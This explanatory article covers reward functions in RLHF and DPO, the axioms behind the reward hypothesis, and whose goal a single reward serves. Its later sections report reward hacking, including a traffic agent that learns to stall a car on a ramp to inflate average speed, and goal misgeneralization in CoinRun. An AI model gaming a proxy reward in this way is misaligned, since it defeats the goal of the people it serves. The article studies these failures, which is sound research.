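# Reward functions as statements of what an AI system should pursue, and the problem of one reward for many users

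## What a reward function is and how it trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, gets a number for what it did, and changes so that actions with higher numbers become more likely. The rule that assigns the number is the reward function. Developers use this training to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions the way people want. They try to state in the reward function what the assistant should pursue.

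A nurse and a patient might both ask a language model, "A potassium test came back at 5.4. What does that mean?" The nurse, in the middle of a shift, wants the reference range and the next step in two lines. The patient, who has just opened a lab report at home, wants to know in plain words what potassium does, whether to worry tonight, and whom to call. Both requests are reasonable, but a reward function that takes only the prompt and the response as input has to give each answer the same number for both people. This raises the questions of how a number can represent a goal at all and whose goal it represents when many people use the same system.

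### States, actions and returns

A state is the situation the system faces at a given moment, and an action is what it does there. A policy, written π, is its rule for choosing: π(action | state) is the probability of each action in each state. After every action come a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. Training aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Because the policy and the world both involve chance, the quantity to maximize is an average over everything that might happen under the policy, the expected discounted return:

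J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each of two steps down a corridor and then gains 10 on arrival. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Leaving the parcel at a nearer door would earn 5 points immediately and nothing afterwards, so the corridor is the better choice. With γ = 0.5, the corridor's return is −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1.0, so the nearer door is better. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is part of the statement of the goal. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be stated in this form.

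For a language model, most of this framework can be reduced to one step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. In that setup, the state is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and the episode ends once the response has its score. Because there is only one reward, r(x, y), no discounting is needed. The policy π(y | x) is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

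### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns r(x, y) from people's judgements, because nobody can write it by hand for something like "a good answer to a medical question".

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers (people paid to judge outputs) four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best one. They used comparisons instead of scores because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. About 5,000 of the labelers' choices were enough to change the style of a 774-million-parameter model. Human judges preferred its output to the untrained version's 88% of the time when the target was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

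InstructGPT applied the same idea to instructions of all kinds. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a starting policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model's dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

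To turn comparisons into rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a, the brief clinical answer to the potassium question, has a reward of 2.0, and b, the plain explanation, has a reward of 1.2. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that labelers will pick the clinical answer 69% of the time. If the rewards were equal, it would predict 50%.

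The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a distribution over words. Fitting adjusts its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if a labeler picks the clinical answer and 1.17 if the labeler picks the plain explanation. Choices that are unlikely under the current rewards therefore have a larger effect on the parameters.

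A reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, because adding 100 to both rewards changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The difference between two rewards measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is for them. The same fitted difference can come from labelers who are each unsure or from two groups of labelers with firm, opposite preferences.

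The predictions are decent. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models by holding out one group of labelers at a time. The models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labelers whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the held-out labelers. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models probably could not have done much better.

### Training the policy

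The last step is to train the policy to score well on the reward model without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the starting policy. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving away. In practice an algorithm called proximal policy optimization samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards the better-scoring ones in small steps.

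Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves away from such text can get high scores for bad answers, which is called reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the policy's output varied. In their style experiments it helped define the task, since the labelers judged style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

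This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work and put to new use:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two responses, a and b, the best policy's odds of a over b are the reference odds times exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

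Suppose the reference model gives the clinical answer 40% of the time and the plain explanation 60%, and β is 0.5. The reference odds of the clinical answer are 0.667 and the multiplier is exp(1.6) = 4.95, so the new odds are 3.30 and the optimal policy gives the clinical answer 77% of the time. Comparing this policy with two alternatives shows why the optimum lies between the reference model and always giving the top-scoring answer.

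| Policy | Probability of clinical answer | Expected reward | KL | Expected reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Best policy | 0.77 | 1.81 | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| Always the clinical answer | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.54 |

The best policy depends heavily on β. At β = 2, it gives the clinical answer about half the time. At β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, although the labelers behind these rewards would choose the plain explanation in 31 comparisons out of 100. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost certain to give any user, including the patient at home, the answer that only a moderate majority of labelers prefer.

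The procedure worked very well as measured by labelers' preferences. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labelers were contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged responses to prompts that came mainly from OpenAI's customers. The labelers could not see a prompt's context, so one judging answers to the potassium question would have had to guess whether a nurse or a patient was asking.

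### Doing without a separate reward model

The sum Z(x) runs over every possible response, so estimating it is expensive and the exact solution is hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The model's prediction of people's choices then depends only on the policy and the reference model. One can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with the same loss that would otherwise fit the reward model.

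The numbers above are consistent with the algebra. For the clinical answer, 0.5 × log(0.77/0.40) is about 0.33; for the plain explanation, 0.5 × log(0.23/0.60) is about −0.47. The difference is 0.8, the same as the gap between the original rewards. So DPO still has an implicit reward function, which anyone can calculate from how far the policy has moved. DPO also makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it hides whatever that assumption hides about who preferred what.

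In the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning version at controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because it is much easier to implement and tune.

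### Automatic checks and AI judges

Human comparisons are no longer the only common source of reward, and for some tasks they are not the main one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the method of choice for drawing out reasoning in language models. In this method, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of the method's success in mathematics and coding. It describes open-ended tasks such as creative writing as an unsolved case, since no program can check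 them against a true answer.

For those tasks, developers increasingly use AI judges. In an older form, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. In the newer rubric method, each prompt comes with weighted criteria, and another language model decides which of them a response meets. In the medical tasks that Plesner and colleagues used, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, including negative weights, divided by the total of all the positive weights. If "gives the normal range" and "says when to seek care" carry 5 points each and "uses unexplained jargon" carries −2, a response that gives the range in unexplained jargon but doesn't say when to seek care earns (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. That rubric suits a patient, but a nurse would write a different one. The people who write the criteria therefore choose whose goal to serve,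 a choice previously made by the people who compared answers.

The judge does not have to be expensive. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of AI judges. Models trained with an inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best judge in each setting. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and other AI models did the final scoring, so the comparison probably makes it look somewhat better than it is. Some weak judges left the trained model worse than before training.

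Their setup also differs from the formulas above in having no effective KL penalty. The exact solution then applies only in the limit as β goes to zero, where the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses. The algorithm also standardizes scores within each group of responses to the same prompt, so here too the learning signal comes from how those responses compare with each other.

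### Reward, utility, preference and welfare

Discussions of these methods often use "reward", "utility", "preference" and "welfare" interchangeably. A reward is the number that training pushes up. A utility is a number that represents how a person or an agent ranks outcomes, including risky ones. A preference is one such ranking, such as one answer over another, and a labeler's choice is imperfect evidence of it. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, regardless of what that person chooses.

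RLHF derives rewards from people's choices by treating those choices as noisy evidence of an underlying utility, so the rewards reflect people's welfare only to the extent that they choose what is good for them. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants a model that maximizes the time users spend on its platform, which those users may not want. A reward model could predict that customer's preferences perfectly, and a policy could earn a very high reward from it, while the platform's users end up worse off.

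## Which goals a reward function can express

The delivery robot's goal was easy to write as rewards, with a small penalty for each step and 10 points on arrival. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal can be written this way. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of ..." of one number that the system receives, the reward.

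*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a later, similarly named hypothesis about intelligence. It holds that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the mental abilities that researchers study. Under this hypothesis, abilities don't each need their own goal, such as parsing sentences for language or separating objects from their background for perception. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A system might learn language and perception by maximizing reward even if no reward function can express some human goals. Reward functions might also be able to express every goal even if no training method can get a system to maximize them.

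### Goals as preferences over histories

Whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the properties a goal must have for a reward function to express it. In the paper, a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a robot sees and does in one morning. Because chance affects what happens, a goal has to rank probability distributions over histories, which are called lotteries. A goal is therefore a preference relation, where A ≿ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B.

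This definition doesn't refer to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. In a given environment, each policy produces a distribution over histories of each length. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good at every length from some point onward. This rule covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever, although they acknowledge other ways to handle endless histories. They also interpret Sutton's "cumulative sum" broadly, letting the discount factor differ from step to step, so plain totals, discounted sums and long-run averages all qualify.

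The hypothesis then becomes the precise claim that, for every preference relation, some reward function and discount rank all policies in the same order as the relation does. For some preference relations, no such reward function and discount exist. If the reward may depend only on the latest observation and action, they exist exactly when the relation satisfies five axioms.

### The axioms of expected utility

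Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Someone offered tea or coffee can prefer one or not mind which, but the axiom doesn't allow them to have no view. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. A person who doesn't mind will take the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, whereas a judge who can't rank a just verdict against a merciful one may still be unable to rank them after a small improvement to either. A goal of serving both justice and mercy can therefore violate completeness.

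Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Someone who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to a bicycle, should prefer the train to a bicycle. Instructions that sound reasonable can violate transitivity. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pick the cheaper of two flats unless the more expensive one is at least 5 square metres larger. The available flats are 50 square metres for $1,000, 53 for $1,050 and 56 for $1,100. The rule favours the 50 over the 53, the 53 over the 56, and the 56 over the 50, so no three reward values can match these preferences.

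Independence requires that a preference between two gambles depend only on the parts where they differ. For every probability p above zero, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana instead of the apple.

Goals that set a limit on an average violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while damaging no more than one a day on average. Plan A delivers 80 parcels a day and damages 1. Plan B delivers 100 and damages 2, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Plan C delivers 50 and damages none. If a coin flip decides each day between A and C, the courier averages 65 deliveries and 0.5 damaged parcels. If it decides between B and C, the averages are 75 and 1.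 Both mixtures respect the limit, so the one with B is better, even though A is better than B on its own.

Some common attitudes to risk violate independence too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox. Many people would take $1 million for certain over an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The options in the first pair share an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second pair, so no utility function fits both preferences.

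Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If someone prefers taxis to buses, and buses to walking in the rain, there should be some odds at which a gamble between the taxi and the walk is as good to them as a guaranteed bus ride.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) analyses one version of a goal that puts safety before everything else. Under this goal, any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a plan worse than every plan that is certain to be safe. A large penalty for the unsafe outcome can't reproduce this ranking. If the penalty is 1,000,000 points, a risky plan that is otherwise worth 10 points more than the safe one still scores higher whenever its risk is below about 1 in 100,000. A larger penalty only lowers that threshold.

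The goal can be expressed with two numbers, the probability of safety and the expected reward, where expected reward matters only if the probabilities of safety are tied. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence can always be represented by a utility of this kind, a list of numbers in order of priority. But in this scheme no benefit justifies even a slight increase in risk, so a courier who followed it literally might never leave the depot. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals without trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

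Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on histories such that A ≿ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and its unit.

### Why a fifth axiom is needed

Given a utility function u, we can define the reward for a step t after a history h as the utility that the step adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms guarantee a reward that expresses the goal, if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. But computing such a reward requires remembering the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a system would rarely see the same one twice. Standard reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

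The extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible is temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for step t followed by lottery A. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where ∼ means "exactly as good as". In terms of utility this is much simpler: u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)). A step that comes before A and B may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it.

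Suppose a day at the beach is worth 10 to a traveller, a day at a museum is worth 4, and a queue is worth −1 and halves the value of whatever follows. A queue and then the beach is worth −1 + 5 = 4, and a queue and then the museum is worth −1 + 2 = 1. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A 2/3 chance of a queue and then the beach, with a 1/3 chance of the museum without a queue, is worth 4. A 2/3 chance of a queue and then the museum, with a 1/3 chance of the beach without a queue, is also worth 4, as the axiom requires.

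Wanting variety violates the axiom. If you don't want the same dinner two nights running, you prefer rice after pasta and pasta after rice, so your ranking depends on what you ate yesterday. Impatience can violate it as well. Bowling and colleagues mention people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If these people keep the same preferences every day, then after 100 days they will prefer the $100 they originally ranked lower.

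### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ such that the empty history has utility 0, expected utility gives the ranking, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. For the delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9, this gives −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.2, the same return as before.

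The proof starts with the utility function u given by the four axioms of expected utility, and defines r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Substituting h for A and the empty history for B in the utility form of the fifth axiom gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the theorem's formula. Conversely, any u that obeys the formula satisfies the fifth axiom, because subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t).

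The preferences therefore determine the discount as well as the reward. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers both by sorting short histories and searching for the break-even gambles that the continuity axiom guarantees exist.

Without the fifth axiom, the formula fails even for simple goals. A Markov reward assigns one number to pasta and another to rice whatever came before, so it can't make the better dinner depend on yesterday's. Including yesterday's dinner in the current state fixes this. In an example with risk, a system receives 0 or 1 point by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1 more. If the goal penalizes variance heavily, the best plan is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the formula's failure here to a violation of the fifth axiom. Recording the first draw in the state recovers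 the best plan but not the full ranking of gambles, because a heavy variance penalty also violates independence. Mixing two certain totals creates variance that neither has alone.

When a language model gives a single answer, the history has only one step, so the fifth axiom adds almost nothing. In a longer conversation, the prompt can contain everything the user and the model have written so far, and the reward can depend on all of it.

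### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

The theorem applies to two kinds of goal. A subjective goal is a preference over what the agent observes, so the agent could compute the reward from its own experience. An objective goal is a preference over what a designer observes, and the designer sends the reward to the agent. The designer may see more than the agent. For example, a cleaning robot's camera points forward, while its owner can see the scratches the robot leaves behind. If the owner's preferences over what the owner observes satisfy the five axioms, a reward function can express them too, although the robot may be unable to predict the reward from its camera.

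RLHF falls under objective goals, since the reward comes from people outside the model. The evidence for the goal is therefore what those people choose, but psychologists, notably Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways in which human choices violate the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from acting on it, so someone who chooses inconsistently may still have a coherent goal. This defends the theorem but is little help to a developer who can learn the goal only from people's choices.

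### Tasks as sets of acceptable behaviour

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier asked which behaviours a reward can single out. In their setup Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for Bob, a learning system in an environment with finitely many states and actions. They consider three notions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
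- a partial ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

A reward function expresses a task if the expected returns from the starting state agree with that task. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three notions of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

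Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller version shows why no reward function can express this goal. A robot alternates between two corridors and can keep left or right in each. People can avoid it easily if it always keeps to the same side, so "left in both" and "right in both" are acceptable and the two mixed policies are not. Let L₁ and R₁ be the total discounted rewards for keeping left or right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. The acceptable policies have returns L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the mixed policies have returns L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair adds up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both mixed ones, their sum would be larger, so no choice of rewards can achieve that. Abel and colleagues work through the opposite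 case, in which the system must take different actions in the two states.

Bowling and colleagues trace such failures to the fifth axiom, because the better side in the second corridor depends on which side the robot took in the first. If the state records the side the robot took last, a reward of 1 point for taking the same side again is enough to express the goal. Abel and colleagues also give an example in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the system never reaches. Rewards are hardly to blame for that case, because both policies produce the same histories and no goal, as Bowling and colleagues define it, could distinguish them.

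There is an efficient way to find out whether a reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the method of Abel and colleagues has three steps:

1. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from one of these in a single state, compute how often the system will take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
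2. Use linear programming to find rewards that make all acceptable policies tie and put every neighbouring policy below them by a margin as large as possible.
3. If the margin is above zero, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

Checking the neighbours is enough because one can improve any suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal, and such a path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour.

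The method requires complete knowledge of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, which nobody could write down for a language model. Abel and colleagues also show that even when some reward can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

They also generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is good evidence that the counterexamples aren't isolated cases, but people don't choose tasks at random, so we can infer little from it about how often a useful task is inexpressible.

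### Several rewards with a minimum for each

Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several reward functions together can express goals that a single one can't. With this method, a policy is acceptable if its expected return on each reward function reaches a set minimum. Miura proved that the method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted frequencies of states and actions as an unacceptable one. It never requires more reward functions than there are unacceptable policies.

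Miura's solution for the mirror-image task also works for the corridors. The first reward gives 1 point for keeping left in the first corridor, −1 for keeping left in the second and 0 for keeping right. The second reward is the negative of the first. Requiring a return of at least −2 on both rewards keeps the return on the first between −2 and 2. The results for the four policies at a discount factor of 0.9 are as follows.

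| First corridor | Second corridor | Return | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.53 | Yes |
| Right | Right | 0 | Yes |
| Left | Right | 5.26 | No |
| Right | Left | −4.74 | No |

The result holds only for deterministic policies. A robot that flips a coin once to choose between the two mixed policies has an expected return of 0.26, which is within the limits, but it always behaves unacceptably. On average it goes left half the time and right half the time in each corridor, as does a robot that flips a coin between the two acceptable policies, so no test on expected rewards can distinguish the two robots. Merging the rewards into a weighted sum would lose the gain even for deterministic policies, because the sum is again a single number.

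Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the Markov reward as one of many ways to write down a goal. They regard a reward as notation and the preferences it stands for as its meaning. They list average reward, constraints, priority orderings and temporal logic (a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "until") among the more expressive alternatives. Markov rewards still have a practical advantage, because efficient algorithms for planning and learning rely on them. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which preferences that may depend on the whole history can still be written as a step-by-step formula. This provides a basis for replacing the full history with a smaller state.

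### Values that have no common measure

Adding memory to the state doesn't let a reward function express a goal that violates completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think this is a serious restriction. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Chang argues that things can only be compared in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, and being clear about what one gives up by writing a reward function.

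One reply is that an agent has to choose anyway. A person with one free hour either takes a walk or has breakfast, and a language model has to give some answer. If the choices are consistent, they amount to a ranking that a reward function can describe.

But a choice doesn't show that the goal contained a ranking. A judge who can't rank justice against mercy may follow a colleague's suggestion without thinking the resulting verdict better. Besides a ranking, expected utility requires an exchange rate that specifies how large a chance of a more just outcome makes up for a sure loss of mercy.

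The difference matters in training because a reward model can't mark two answers as incomparable. Suppose the rewards of two such answers differ by 0.1 only because of which comparisons the labelers happened to make. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it almost always gives that answer. The reply is right that the system needs some rule for such cases, but the rule doesn't have to be a ranking. A developer could have the model present both answers or ask the user.

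### The assumption of a single preference relation

All of these results start from one preference relation, held by either the agent or a designer, and the theorem guarantees a reward function only if that relation is coherent. The nurse and the patient who ask about a potassium test could each satisfy all five axioms. The theorem would then give the nurse a reward function that favours the brief clinical answer and the patient another that favours the plain explanation. Each function has its own arbitrary unit, so we can't compare their values to tell whose preference is stronger.

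The theorem does not provide a third preference relation for the two users together. Someone has to construct it, and it may violate the axioms even if each user's preferences satisfy them, for instance because majority votes can cycle or because users discount the future differently. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, a blog post on Sutton's hypothesis, raises the question of whether a single number can represent people who value different things, especially when a system has to decide that one person wants something more than another does. The hypothesis could be true of every individual user without answering that question.

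## How a reward differs from the goal it stands for

Suppose the patient with the potassium result is the assistant's only user and has preferences that satisfy all five axioms. A reward function that expresses the patient's goal then exists, but developers still have to find it, and training still has to produce a system that pursues it. The reward used in training can differ from the intended goal, which is called reward misspecification, and the trained system can come to pursue something other than that reward, which is called goal misgeneralization.

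An observer can tell the two failures apart by how the system scores on its training reward. A system with a misspecified reward scores well for behaviour its designer didn't want, while a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly in new situations.

### When the reward leaves something out

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each task and nine flawed substitutes across the four tasks. They then trained systems on the substitutes and scored the systems' behavior by the true reward.

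In one traffic task, the goal is a short average commute, but the system is rewarded for a high average speed. Suppose ten cars are on a highway and an eleventh, which the system controls, is about to join from a ramp. If it joins, all eleven drive at 50 km/h and take 12 minutes to cover 10 kilometres. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten drive at 60 km/h and take 10 minutes. Stopping raises the average speed from 50 to 54.5 km/h while the car waits, but if that car takes an hour to arrive, the average commute rises from 12 to 14.5 minutes. Pan and colleagues found that small models let the car merge, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp.

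In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the models grew, and in four of these it fell suddenly at a certain size. Giving the right considerations the wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases. Measuring the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commuting time, caused harm in three of four. In most cases the substitute reward had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so checking the correlation beforehand would have given little warning.

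Greater ability didn't always lead to worse results. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving without shooting also raised the game score, because planes that survive longer pass more checkpoints. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real reward functions go wrong. But the experiment shows that a reward can work well for a weak system and fail for a stronger one.

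### When the reward is right and the system learns something else

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which matched the designers' goal. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

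To test whether the character was heading for the wall behind the coin, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The same correct reward had produced a policy that moved right and a critic that favoured the wall, neither of which tracked the coin.

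A character that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the success rate can be fairly high even if the system hardly pursues the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained system got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline system in 55.50%.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the system to find them anywhere.

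Variety in training helps only if someone knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well, so it couldn't determine which goal the system would learn.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that a system's path was directed at some goal with the explanation that the system was following a rule that serves no goal. In a small grid world, a system that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a system that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

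### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot for places with grass and dirt, and her reward function encourages it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward as written will drive into it.

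Let w* be the true value of crossing a cell of each terrain, w̃ the values Alice wrote, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(k × w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists how many cells of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, if it follows w̃ in M̃. The product w*·φ̃ is then the true value of that behaviour, and k is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible intention:

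P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(k × w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the probability before seeing Alice's reward. Z(w*) adds up the exponential term over every reward she could have written.

Suppose Alice could have written one of two rewards, and she wrote the one that penalizes grass. In M̃, that reward sends the robot over five cells of dirt, and the other, which ignores grass, sends it over three cells of grass. The robot considers three possible intentions, equally likely at first, and k is 1.

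| True value per cell of dirt, grass, lava | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance that Alice writes the grass penalty | Probability after seeing her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −1 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| −1, −3, −100 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −5 | −3 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Alice's choice is strong evidence that she wants the robot to avoid grass, but it tells us nothing about lava, because the first two intentions lead to the same behaviour wherever there is no lava.

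Now the robot can cross two cells of dirt and two of lava, or take a detour over eight cells of dirt. The detour's total reward is −8 whatever Alice wants. The direct route's is −4 if lava is as harmless as dirt and −202 if it is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, so it takes the detour. Maximizing the average reward over Alice's possible intentions would be the same as planning with a single averaged reward function, which ignores the uncertainty the method inferred.

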